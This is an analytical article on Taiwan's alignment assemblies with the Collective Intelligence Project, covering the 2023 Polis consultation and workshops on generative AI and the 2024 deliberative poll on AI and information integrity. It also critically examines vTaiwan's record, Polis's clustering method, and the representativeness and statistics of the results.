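# Taiwan's alignment assembly with the Ministry of Digital Affairs and the Collective Intelligence Project

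## What an alignment assembly is and why Taiwan held one

An alignment assembly is a process in which members of the public help decide how artificial intelligence should behave or how governments should regulate it. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in August 2022. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, joined CIP's programme in May 2023, and two exercises followed. In the summer of 2023, the ministry held an online consultation and two workshops on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound. On 23 March 2024, 447 people took part in an online deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of the population before and after discussion. They discussed using AI to protect information integrity, meaning the accuracy and traceability of information in circulation. The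 ministry calls both exercises alignment assemblies, and many accounts treat them as one.

### What CIP meant by alignment

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) objects to a few people making decisions about AI on everyone's behalf. Its *Alignment Assemblies* page lists choices they already make: when to release a model, how much risk to accept, and which principles should govern a model's behaviour. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which technologists build, investors choose what gets built, regulators steer away from the worst risks, and everybody assumes that the public good will result. CIP thinks AI moves too fast and reaches too many parts of life for this arrangement to work. It argues that a handful of firms cannot set a public vision through market incentives, and that policymakers are still arguing over the basics of social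 media.

The proposed remedy is to align technology with collective values by holding assemblies where ordinary people talk about their needs, hopes and fears. CIP wanted the results to reach those with power over AI's direction within months, starting with AI companies and policymakers. In *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that many people in the industry believe in democracy but assume that the public would not understand the questions, or that asking the public is impossible.

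In technical AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. A model aligned in this sense could still serve goals that most people would reject. When CIP uses the word, it is concerned with where the goals come from. The ministry blurred the two senses when it joined. In its announcement, it promised to address AI's "Alignment Problem" (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023), but it offered public consensus on needs and risks, which does not make a model follow instructions.

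*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), which has a CIP co-author, applies the term "alignment" to governments and firms as well as AI. Under its definition, a powerful system is aligned when the future it works towards is the one people want on reflection. People want different things, so any single decision needs a rule for combining their judgements, and the paper takes no position on which rule is right. In Taiwan that rule came largely from Polis, open-source voting software that identifies statements supported by opposing groups.

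### The 2023 roadmap and the ministry

CIP's roadmap for 2023 had five pilots. With participants from the White House's Summit for Democracy, it asked what policymakers around the world thought generative AI would do to democracy. With OpenAI, it had members of the US public rank the risks of large language models, to inform model testing and release decisions. With Anthropic, it had about a thousand Americans write a "constitution" of behavioural principles, on which Anthropic then trained a model. With Creative Commons, which publishes widely used free licences, it asked how the foundation should respond when AI developers train on work under those licences. With Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, it posed the question "How should the Ideathon, and Taiwan's governmental policy more broadly ..."

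The Ideathon is the ministry's annual public competition for ideas about the future. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, Tang told OpenAI staff that entrants to the 2023 edition would describe living with AI in 2040, for instance as a news report from that year. The question therefore covered both a contest and national policy. CIP listed the topics as copyright, compensation, bias, fair use, public services and wider social effects. It committed to results that would "directly structure the Ideathon" and enter policy over the following year.

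The ministry was as new as CIP. Taiwan created it in August 2022, and its first head was Tang, a programmer who had been a minister without portfolio since 2016. In an interview on the transcript site archive.tw (2025), Tang called it the only digital ministry known to combine public digital services, oversight of large platforms and cybersecurity, and summed this up as participation, progress and safety in one "integrated circuit". The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP Whitepaper* is organised around the same three terms and describes a "trilemma" in which societies give up one to get the other two. The timing of the assembly was also practical, because the cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI and the ministry expected the pilot to inform policymakers and developers.

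Tang was on both sides of the partnership. CIP listed Tang, then a serving minister, on its alignment assemblies team alongside its two founders. Tang left the ministry in 2024 and then took up a senior research fellowship at CIP, according to Kramer's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*. Much of the published account of Taiwan's assemblies comes from Tang, the ministry or CIP, so their judgements of success deserve less weight.

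### g0v and vTaiwan

CIP described the Taiwanese pilot as an adaptation of vTaiwan, a volunteer-run process for consulting the public on new laws. vTaiwan grew out of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic-minded programmers that formed in 2012 out of frustration with official websites and data. Members rebuilt government sites and published their versions at the same addresses, with "gov" changed to "g0v".

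In spring 2014, students and activists in the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's legislature for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Volunteers from g0v handled broadcasts and documentation during the protest, and emerged with more public credibility than the government. That December, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister responsible for technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy rationally. According to *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016), she offered in return that the government would be bound by what people decided there. Volunteers had the platform running within weeks.

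The first case, on rules for closely held companies, opened on 1 February 2015, and the rules became law on 1 May. The case ran on ordinary forum software, which needed three full-time volunteer moderators and typically drew only tens of people to a topic. The volunteers then switched to Polis, where participants submit short statements or vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but cannot reply to anyone. The software groups people who vote alike. Barry reports that participation rose a hundredfold after the change.

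By 2016 the process had four stages:

1. Organisers circulate a Polis survey through Facebook advertisements and the networks of affected groups.
2. Scholars and officials respond to the results in a broadcast public meeting.
3. Affected parties meet in person, with facilitators from both government and civil society, while others follow online.
4. The government commits itself to the points of consensus, or explains point by point why it cannot yet carry them out.

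The last stage is weaker than Tsai's offer, since it lets the government decline if it gives reasons. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) gives the facilitated conversations as much weight as the software, because those before Polis produce better statements to vote on and those afterwards turn the shared statements into recommendations that officials can use.

### The Uber case

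The case that made vTaiwan famous began in the summer of 2015, when Uber's unlicensed drivers were in conflict with Taiwan's taxi trade. The ministries of transport, finance and economic affairs disagreed. Tang told OpenAI how the organisers chose nine opening statements so that nobody would feel shut out. Three were profile questions, such as whether the respondent drove for a living. Each ministry picked one that summed up its position. The organisers based the remaining three on the public positions of Uber, the taxi union and the rural driving co-operatives.

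The survey ran for four weeks. *Sorting a Public?*, by Moats and Tseng, counts 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes; looser accounts give 3,000 or even 4,000 participants. Within days, Polis showed a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group about twice as large. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), members of both groups then began writing about passenger safety and insurance to win votes from the other side. Seven statements ended with nearly universal support, including one that private passenger vehicles should be registered and another that drivers should be free to join several fleets.

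Those points set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Officials from the transport ministry and the tax administration attended, and several said they had never been to such a meeting, according to the archive.tw (2015) transcript. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The taxi drivers' association said it could work with Uber's taxi service on acceptable terms. On 23 May 2016 the government pledged to ratify the consensus. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and app-based taxis could operate as long as they did not charge less than the metered fare, showed the driver's identity and reported each fare for tax.

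Many retellings stop there, but in a July 2016 interview on archive.tw (2016), Tang described how the new administration meant to move UberX drivers into legal alternatives, partly by cancelling Uber's permission to invest in Taiwan. In December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, about $780,000, in a bill that Fortune (2016) described as aimed at Uber. The company later restarted through rental-car firms. Two years after that, it complained in Uber's *Service Continues* that the transport ministry had excluded it and its drivers from a consultation on new rental rules. According to Tang on archive.tw, Uber eventually registered as a taxi fleet, and taxis were allowed to drop the yellow paint and vary their prices with demand.

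The consensus did shape the rules, but it took years, with heavy fines adding pressure. Moats and Tseng also question the account of Polis bringing two sides to a consensus. When they read the comments in sequence, they found more nuanced positions than "for" and "against", and the plotted votes looked like one long spectrum that the algorithm had split in two. Some of the polarisation that Polis helped people overcome may have come from the way it grouped them.

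### How often the government acted

vTaiwan is usually said to have handled 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action. That figure appears in Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of a book that Tang co-wrote. An older version, in a draft of g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, uses a looser standard. It gives 26 cases by February 2018, 80% of them followed by "some decisive government action". In 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a long deadlock over online alcohol sales, and the government put their proposals into a draft bill within weeks. A new administration then withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. A case like that could count as government action without changing anything. Eighty per cent of 28 is about 22 issues, but Tang, talking to OpenAI in 2023, credited vTaiwan with "half a dozen laws", plus regulations such as those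 on Uber.

The government did not have to respond. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, an account by the developers of Polis, describes participation by officials as mandatory, but MIT Technology Review found in 2018 that the government could ignore the outcome. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Tang made a similar point more gently in a January 2020 interview on archive.tw (2020), saying that the power to make ministries answer rested with the minister in office. A bill to require a response by law had failed, and Tang expected a future digital ministry to take up the issue. The book chapter, written after that ministry existed, still lists the lack of any mandate among vTaiwan's difficulties, along with the pandemic, the burden on volunteers and a narrow range of subjects.

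Use of vTaiwan also declined. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, a 2023 slide deck by Lin, Yang and colleagues, all from the vTaiwan community, dates more than twenty topics to 2015–2017 and only three to the following six years. Beth Noveck, who directs the GovLab, a research centre on public participation, had long promoted vTaiwan as a model. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, she conceded that its early success had not lasted and repeated Hsu's remark that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that by 2025 vTaiwan had five to seven active volunteers and no direct government support, and that its organisers had no figures on how many policies they had shaped.

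Tang defends vTaiwan by arguing that its methods moved elsewhere, and the argument has some merit. By January 2020, a network of civil servants trained in public participation had used a similar process in 60 cases. On Join, the official petition site, participating agencies must answer, point by point, any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. The 2023 assembly was another government-run process that drew on vTaiwan's methods. Those methods were a tested way of finding agreement, but earlier processes had rarely obliged anyone to act on what was agreed.

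### From March 2023 to March 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The ministry and CIP start work together around the Summit for Democracy |
| 25 May 2023 | The ministry announces that it has joined the alignment assemblies programme |
| July 2023 | The Ideathon opens a dialogue on "Democratizing AI Futures"; the Polis consultation runs through the month |
| 26 August 2023 | First workshop on generative AI, in Taipei |
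| 2 September 2023 | Second workshop on generative AI, in Tainan |
| 23 March 2024 | Online deliberative poll on AI and information integrity |

The 2023 exercise was about generative AI in general. In a speech that September, *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, Tang named information manipulation as a possible harm, along with over-reliance on AI and its emotional effects. False and manipulated information became the main subject only with the March 2024 poll.

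In 2023, the vTaiwan volunteers had an AI project separate from the ministry's consultation, under OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants and in partnership with Chatham House, the British policy institute. Findings from the volunteers' events on AI ethics and localisation are therefore not results of the alignment assembly. The two projects are easy to confuse because the ministry had borrowed vTaiwan's method and OpenAI was one of CIP's partners.

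## The 2023 consultation and workshops on generative AI

The Polis consultation on generative AI ran on the ministry's site, polis.tw, for people with an interest in the subject. National Chengchi University then held the two one-day workshops for the ministry. The organisers put the voting first because they wanted to find out where people disagreed and then use the workshops to learn why.

### How Polis finds agreement

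Polis shows participants one another's statements one at a time. Few people vote on everything, so the software picks what to show next by a weighted lottery. According to its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the weights favour statements that are new, that win agreement, or that help to tell people with different views apart. The analysis has four steps:

1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone has not voted on a statement, Polis fills in that statement's average. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
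2. It reduces the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map. The filled-in averages pull people who voted little towards the middle, so Polis pushes them back out. Someone who voted on 21 of 126 statements ends up about 2.4 times as far from the centre.
3. It looks for clusters on the map by a method called k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.
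4. It gives each statement a consensus score. For every group, it divides the number of members who agreed, plus one, by the number who voted, plus two. It then multiplies the results for all the groups together.

The extra one and two stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. The multiplication means that one unwilling group can sink a statement. Suppose that 90 people fall into groups of 40, 40 and 10, and all of them vote on two statements:

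| Statement | Agree in group 1 (of 40) | Agree in group 2 (of 40) | Agree in group 3 (of 10) | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 36 | 2 | 84% | 39/42 × 37/42 × 3/12 ≈ 0.20 |
| B | 31 | 31 | 8 | 78% | 32/42 × 32/42 × 9/12 ≈ 0.44 |

Statement A has more supporters, but only two of them belong to the smallest group. More than three-quarters of every group supports B, so Polis ranks it higher. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls this measure "group-informed consensus". The score should only be used to rank statements within one consultation, because each additional group multiplies it by another number below one.

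### What the votes showed

By 1 August 2023, when the organisers settled the design of the workshops, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, about 21 votes each. Polis sorted 260 of them into three groups, and the other 143 had probably voted on fewer than seven statements.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* describes group A as people who cared more about human contact and expected AI to change some things, group B as fairly neutral, and group C as more optimistic about AI as a tool. The organisers saw no serious conflict between the three groups. They tentatively concluded that the majority were positive about generative AI but wanted controls in certain fields.

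The three groups are partly a product of the method. The 403 participants cast 17% of the 50,778 votes possible on the 126 statements. Even if the 260 people in the groups had cast all of those votes, averages would still replace missing votes in almost three-quarters of their table. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for data like Polis votes, and that other clustering methods aim more directly at representing people fairly. The grouping is at least repeatable. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reran the analysis of 180 conversations from different random starting points and got identical results in 97.8% of cases. But a repeatable method can still divide a single spectrum of opinion into separate groups, as may have happened in the Uber case.

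The votes on single statements are easier to interpret than the groups. These are some of the strongest agreements and the widest splits, translated from the Chinese:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label the sources it draws on | 95% | not listed | 145 |
| Questions of intellectual property and legal liability need thorough examination | 94% | not listed | 155 |
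| Officials who use AI in their work should be trained for it | 92% | not listed | 155 or 166 |
| AI can lighten civil servants' load, but the risk of leaking confidential information needs study | 87% | not listed | 165 |
| Things that people make are more meaningful than things that AI makes | 60% | 20% | 163 |
| People exaggerate the dangers of new technology and can use it without knowing how it works | 55% | 34% | 185 |
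| AI will take the world from a post-truth era to a no-truth era | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| Government use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

The official English version gets two of these wrong. It gives the share who disagreed that government use of AI is trustworthy as 5% instead of 35%, which makes the consultation's sharpest split look like mild approval. It also reverses the statement about human work, so that 60% appear to find things more meaningful when AI makes them. The Chinese draft, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, has both right.

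Some figures are weak in both languages. The split over trust in government rests on 48 votes, and no whole number of people out of 48 comes to 36%, so either the percentage or the count is probably wrong. The "no-truth" statement, with 183 votes, is better evidence of a division. One statement that compares the rise of AI to the rise of Google has 100% agreement, but from only 27 votes. Under Polis's own formula, unanimous agreement among nine voters in each group scores about 0.75, lower than the score of about 0.82 for 95% agreement among 60 voters in each group. Another statement, on not relying entirely on AI for security and court judgments, appears twice with different results, 92% of 157 votes and 89% of 77.

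The 95% for labelling sources also needs care because it is an overall share, and the organisers do not list the statement among those on which all three groups agreed. Their lists are incomplete, so the omission does not prove that one group withheld agreement. Training for officials is on both lists, so it is the safer example of cross-group consensus.

Many of the popular statements were also easy to agree with. Small and colleagues advise that a statement should ideally express a single opinion, but the statement about civil servants combines a benefit with a warning, and people could agree with it because of either one. The votes are consistent with a public that wanted conditions on official use of AI and was divided over whether to trust it.

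Whether these results amount to consensus is disputed. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that the developers of Polis have replaced agreement reached through discussion with a pattern that software finds in votes. One of Connor's sources, the leader of a Dutch civic association, gave up on Polis after a single trial because the "consensus" statements had no real connection with one another. Taiwan's list has the same problem. It runs from legal liability for AI-generated work to advice about using AI with a positive attitude, and nobody had to reconcile the items until the workshops.

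### The workshops in Taipei and Tainan

The organisers drew up six topics, one for each table:

- the government's internal use of AI
- new law and supervision
- identifying reliable information
- open data
- intellectual property
- education and human cognition

Most of these match a split in the votes. People had disagreed about trusting the government, a "no-truth" era, copyright costs, and whether students who rely on AI lose social skills. But none of the ten split statements the organisers listed concerns supervision, so that topic must have come mainly from the news and research they also consulted.

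Each table was to have six people from relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. The organisers assigned experts to tables by field and most of the volunteers at random. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, the science minister, Tsung-Tsong Wu, attended the Tainan session and praised the ministry for consulting citizens about AI.

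The day opened with a short play, because the organisers wanted people to connect the topics with their own lives before arguing about policy. In the play, an office worker finds a design competition less than ten hours before it closes, makes an entry with generative AI in under six hours, and faces disqualification when a reviewer spots other people's work in it. At a school, a pupil writes software that can make the teacher look like the model Lin Chi-ling, and a classmate uses it to fake a picture of the pupil crying. A parent takes this for bullying and storms into the office of a dean, who is generating official documents with AI.

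In the first round, participants shared what they liked and disliked about AI, then discussed its effects on individuals, affected communities, society and national government. Each table reported to the others. In the second round, participants discussed solutions and sorted them under three headings: laws and rules, strategies and plans, and competition projects. Notes were put on posters, and the facilitators used them to write each table's suggestions. The third heading came from the organisers, which helps to explain why recommendations about competitions appear alongside those about national regulation.

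In Taipei, the participants asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves. They also worried about false information and about AI limiting human thought and creativity. They recommended regular public hearings, more workshops, and official guidance on how to trace the sources of AI output. They also thought companies should set up internal AI review committees or teams similar to fact-checking teams.

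Participants in Tainan put more weight on industry and regulation. They wanted clear national rules and help for industries to upgrade. They strongly recommended compulsory marking of AI-made work with a label or an identifying code, and checks by the government or a network of volunteers. A more unusual proposal was for companies to supply databases for the government to register.

National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in 'Democratizing AI Futures' Social Dialogue* (2023) describes a similar contrast. Two members of the college used AI to transcribe and summarise the discussions. They found that the Taipei discussions dealt more with ethics, while the Tainan discussions dealt more with practical uses and whether the law could keep up.

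People agreed less once they discussed details. Online, 95% had wanted AI content to label its sources. In Taipei, most tables wanted sources to be traceable and clearly recorded, but a few thought this completely unnecessary. Some tables also wanted personal details removed from data and a way for people to withdraw.

The three stages of the exercise differed even more clearly on the Ideathon's own rules, the question closest to most participants' experience. In the online vote, 66% of 48 voters wanted a separate award for AI work. Most Taipei tables saw no need for separate categories as long as entrants disclosed how, or how much, they had used AI. The Tainan recommendations favoured categories based on the share of AI in the work, once the organisers had decided whether the contest was testing technology, the humanities or a balance of human and machine. One Tainan table suggested a category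 for people who write prompts. The English report calls them "singing groups", a translation of Chinese slang for prompt writing that literally means "chanting".

### The Talk to the City report

The AI Objectives Institute, an American non-profit, used its Talk to the City software to make an interactive report from the consultation's open data. Polis groups people by their votes alone, while Talk to the City uses a language model to group statements by meaning. The institute's *Process Card* (2024) describes how the model extracts opinions from the data, sorts them into topics and subtopics, and suggests where groups of respondents disagree. Readers can go from a summary back to the statements behind it. The institute's *Talk to the City* page lists the report, "GenAI Taiwan 2023", in English and Mandarin.

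Official descriptions of the tool were more ambitious than this. Yen-Lin Huang, who worked on the project, said in the speech *Democratizing AI* (Huang, 2023) that the tool lets people talk with a "virtual collective opinion leader". *Echoes of the Past, Voices of the Future*, a PDIS post on a Taiwanese government blog, describes people who missed the workshop reading participants' views and holding "dialogues" with AI.

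In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang said there had been no way to import the videos of the two workshops. Staff were instead using the transcripts to adjust TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. In the ministry's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, from a meeting later that autumn, Turan, from the institute, confirmed that the chat feature was not yet out. The original report therefore covered the online statements but not the face-to-face discussions.

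Turan had doubts about the chat feature. Asked whether a chatbot would represent a community accurately, Turan answered "probably not" and expected the written reports to be much better. Tang was less worried about distortion, and argued that a paraphrase the speaker barely accepts may be the one that reaches the other side. That approach is reasonable in a negotiation, where the speaker can object, but it is poorly suited to keeping a public record of what people said.

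The written reports also contain mistakes. In a test on interviews with formerly imprisoned people in Michigan, the AI Objectives Institute extracted 529 claims and had to correct or remove 4.91% of them. It warned that up to 10% of the opinions in its reports so far were duplicates or filed under the wrong topic. These figures are only a rough guide to the Taiwanese report, which used short written statements.

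### Who took part, and whom they could speak for

The two workshops had 95 participants. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang said the ministry invited people who had raised very good points online. According to the organisers' report, however, most participants were Ideathon entrants who volunteered, and the rest were invited experts and scholars.

The participants were not representative of Taiwan's population. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, 61.1% were men, about 40% were aged 18 to 29, and about 87% were under 50. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design. Schools and government think tanks accounted for 41.9% of participants, companies and civil society groups for 40.9%, and government for 17.2%. The online voters were also self-selected, and Huang describes them as Ideathon attendees.

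The organisers acknowledged the imbalance but argued that it made sense to ask past entrants, since one purpose of the workshops was to decide how the Ideathon should change its entry rules now that entrants could use generative AI. This is a good defence as far as the contest goes, because designers who might enter know how a disclosure rule would burden them, which most people in a random sample of the public would not.

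The same report goes much further, claiming that the results are enough to give national policy a "legitimate foundation" and to be its main point of reference. The defence of the guest list does not justify this claim. National rules on AI also affect older people, people in other trades and people who will never enter an Ideathon, and few of them attended. A workshop like this can still give policymakers ideas and objections, but it cannot show how many people in Taiwan share those views, and its recommendations carry no mandate from those who were absent.

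The organisers also thought six topics were too many for one day. Some participants knew little about their topic, and contributions ranged from scholarship and practical experience to pure imagination. The report concludes that citizen consensus is not enough to deal with the problems AI raises, and that deeper analysis needs people who have worked with the technology or trained in it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with CIP's founding idea for the programme, that everyone should get to decide about AI.

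The organisers recommended that future events focus on a single topic or a particular occupation. If the results had to represent society, they suggested sampling people instead of relying on volunteers. The ministry's next assembly, in March 2024, covered only information integrity and began with a random sample.

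## The 2024 deliberative poll on information integrity

Ordinary polls often record opinions on questions that people have hardly thought about. In deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, organisers survey a random sample of the population and give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey again. According to *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the changes in their answers show what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged.

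In a deliberative poll, the organisers choose the participants and write the proposals, and participants don't have to reach agreement. A Polis consultation instead maps the views of whoever takes part, using statements the participants write. A deliberative poll's results describe an informed public only if the sample resembles the public and the discussion caused the changes in opinion. Both conditions are in doubt for the Taiwanese poll.

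### The organisers and CIP

Four organisations ran the poll, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*. They were the ministry's Administration for Digital Industries, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, the Industrial Technology Research Institute and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Mei-Fang Fan led the project at the university. Fan's university CV, *范玫芳特聘教授簡歷* (2025), lists the project as a commission from the ministry and the research institute that ran from February to June 2024.

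The accounts cited here do not give CIP any part in designing, funding or running the poll. The ministry's announcement mentions CIP only as an existing partner, and Stanford's notice, *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, does not mention it. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) describes the partnership as background and credits the university and Stanford with organising the event. The ministry calls the poll an alignment assembly because it belongs to the work the ministry began as CIP's partner. The method came from an older collaboration between the university and Stanford, which had already produced polls on net-zero emissions in 2022 and responsible AI in 2023.

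In December 2023, the ministry and the research institute had set up an AI Product and System Evaluation Center to test language models. One of the poll's proposals was that this centre should test for information integrity as well, so the two organizations also had an interest in the answer.

### How the organisers found 447 people

The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from 111, the number reserved for government messages. They received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%. From these respondents they drew a stratified sample, choosing people so that the mix of genders, ages and regions matched Taiwan's population. They also aimed for 53.6% of the sample to need a computer or the internet at work, to match the share of employees found in a government report.

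The organizers separately recruited digital industry workers through digital and news media companies and online social networks. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang said the participants included more than 100 media practitioners, who were among the first to feel the effects of generative AI.

On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people took part in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve groups consisted of digital practitioners and 32 of other citizens. Liu reports that 436 people stayed for the whole event and completed both surveys.

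### The afternoon's discussions

Seven scholars had met in February to advise on the briefing materials and suggest experts. The materials introduced generative AI and set out arguments for and against each proposal. Two videos of about four and a half minutes opened the discussions, which covered four questions:

1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more strongly, or should the government supervise them more?
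2. How should platforms use AI to help people analyse new threats to information integrity?
3. How should platforms use AI to help users maintain information integrity?
4. How should platforms use AI to raise the standards of information integrity?

Only the first question offers a choice between policies. The other three assume that platforms should use AI for this purpose and ask how.

The groups met by video on Stanford's platform, which has no human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and by default gets 45 seconds. An urgent interruption can last 15 seconds. Participants who have been silent for about three minutes get a private prompt, which may include the briefing argument the group has discussed least. A group moves to the next topic when more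 than half of those who respond to a poll want to, or when time runs out. Human supervisors can watch the rooms and step in if someone is abusive.

Towards the end of a session, each member can propose a question for the experts. The group ranks the proposals, helps members improve them, and chooses two. In Taiwan, people asked how the government could make foreign companies pay fines, and whether a fine would deter a company that had earned more by breaking the rules. They also asked how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech. The panel that answered had eight experts according to the ministry's full report, but ten according to its announcement.

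The lack of a human moderator is probably not a serious weakness. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, cite a randomised trial in Finland that compared the platform with human-moderated groups, both in person and on ordinary video calls. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. The Taiwanese participants rated the platform 8.12 out of 10 for equal participation.

Time was a bigger constraint, because the rooms were open for only two hours in total. Stanford's usual settings reserve 15 minutes of each session for writing questions and about five for instructions. If the organisers kept those settings, about 70 minutes were left for the four topics after the videos. The survey covered 17 policy proposals, so each group of ten would have had about four minutes to discuss each one. Participants rated the group discussions at 7.01, the lowest score for any part of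 the event, while the handbook and the expert session each got 8.00.

Many participants may have had even less discussion than the timetable allowed. The ministry says that all 447 attended both sessions, which would total almost 900 hours if everyone had stayed throughout. Gelauff and colleagues record 582 hours, or about an hour and a quarter for each of the 468 people assigned to a room. Groups that finished early could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

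### What changed between the surveys

Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The organisers counted 6 to 10 as agreement, 5 as neutral and anything lower as disagreement. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* gives most results as the final level of agreement and the change. Subtracting the change gives the earlier level:

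| Proposal | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
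| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should automatically detect and label posts with AI-generated content | 92.8% | 88.4% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should send corrections to users who have seen misinformation | 88.8% | 82.1% | −6.7 |
| Platforms should offer training to users who often see misinformation | not listed | 75.0% | not listed |
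| The evaluation centre should test AI for information integrity | not listed | 87.9% | average score up from 8.14 to 8.19 |
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% | −2.7 |
| Platforms' generative AI should rely mainly on internationally accredited information | 86.6% | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
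| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Platforms should put educational material in users' feeds | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| Platforms should offer an easy way to report content and appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | −4.3 |

Agreement fell on 14 of the 17 proposals, though it stayed above 75% on all but one of those. The ministry's summary gives a different impression because it highlights the 2.6-point rise on detecting AI content and the slight rise on testing by the evaluation centre. Among 436 participants, a 2.6-point rise is a net change of about 11 people. Agreement fell by 4.4 points on the closely related proposal to detect and label AI content, and the two proposals ended less than a point apart. Nearly everyone seems to have supported detection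 both before and after the discussion.

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is much harder to attribute to chance, since 27.5 points is a net loss of about 120 supporters. An ordinary poll taken that morning would have found more than four-fifths of the participants in favour. The ministry does not explain what changed their minds. Other deliberative polls have produced similar drops. In a London poll in 2010, support for making politicians and civil servants fully disclose their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. People readily support transparency until they hear its drawbacks, and the briefing materials in Taiwan gave arguments against every proposal.

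Participants also became more likely to see both benefits and harms in AI. The share who thought it had a positive effect on their daily lives rose from 67.2% to 76.5%, while the share who saw a negative effect more than doubled, from 16.1% to 34.9%. Both shares also rose in questions about work and personal life. The two answers are compatible, since someone can learn about both new uses for AI and new dangers.

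Trust in the ministry rose 9.2 points to 68.2%, and trust in scholars and experts rose 9.8 points to 71.2%. The share of people who felt their opinion mattered in their community rose 17.3 points to 60.8%. The average number of correct answers on the knowledge quiz increased from 3.48 to 3.97. The trust figures should be read with some caution because the participants had just spent an afternoon as guests of the ministry, which had commissioned the survey.

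### Whether deliberation caused the changes

The organisers concluded that attitudes towards the proposals became "cautious rather than extreme". The percentages support this only weakly because they don't measure how strongly people agreed. Someone who moved from 10 to 6 still counts as agreeing despite becoming much more cautious, and someone who moved from 6 to 5 no longer counts despite hardly changing. The report does not give the spread of scores before and after, which would be needed to show that people left the extremes.

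Even a narrower spread might not be due to the discussion. The organisers compared each person's two answers with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change is larger than chance would produce. The test cannot show whether people changed their answers because they deliberated or because they took the same survey twice. Researchers usually separate these effects with a control group that takes both surveys but skips the event. The report mentions no such group, although the more than 1,300 people who replied to the text messages but did not take part might have served as one.

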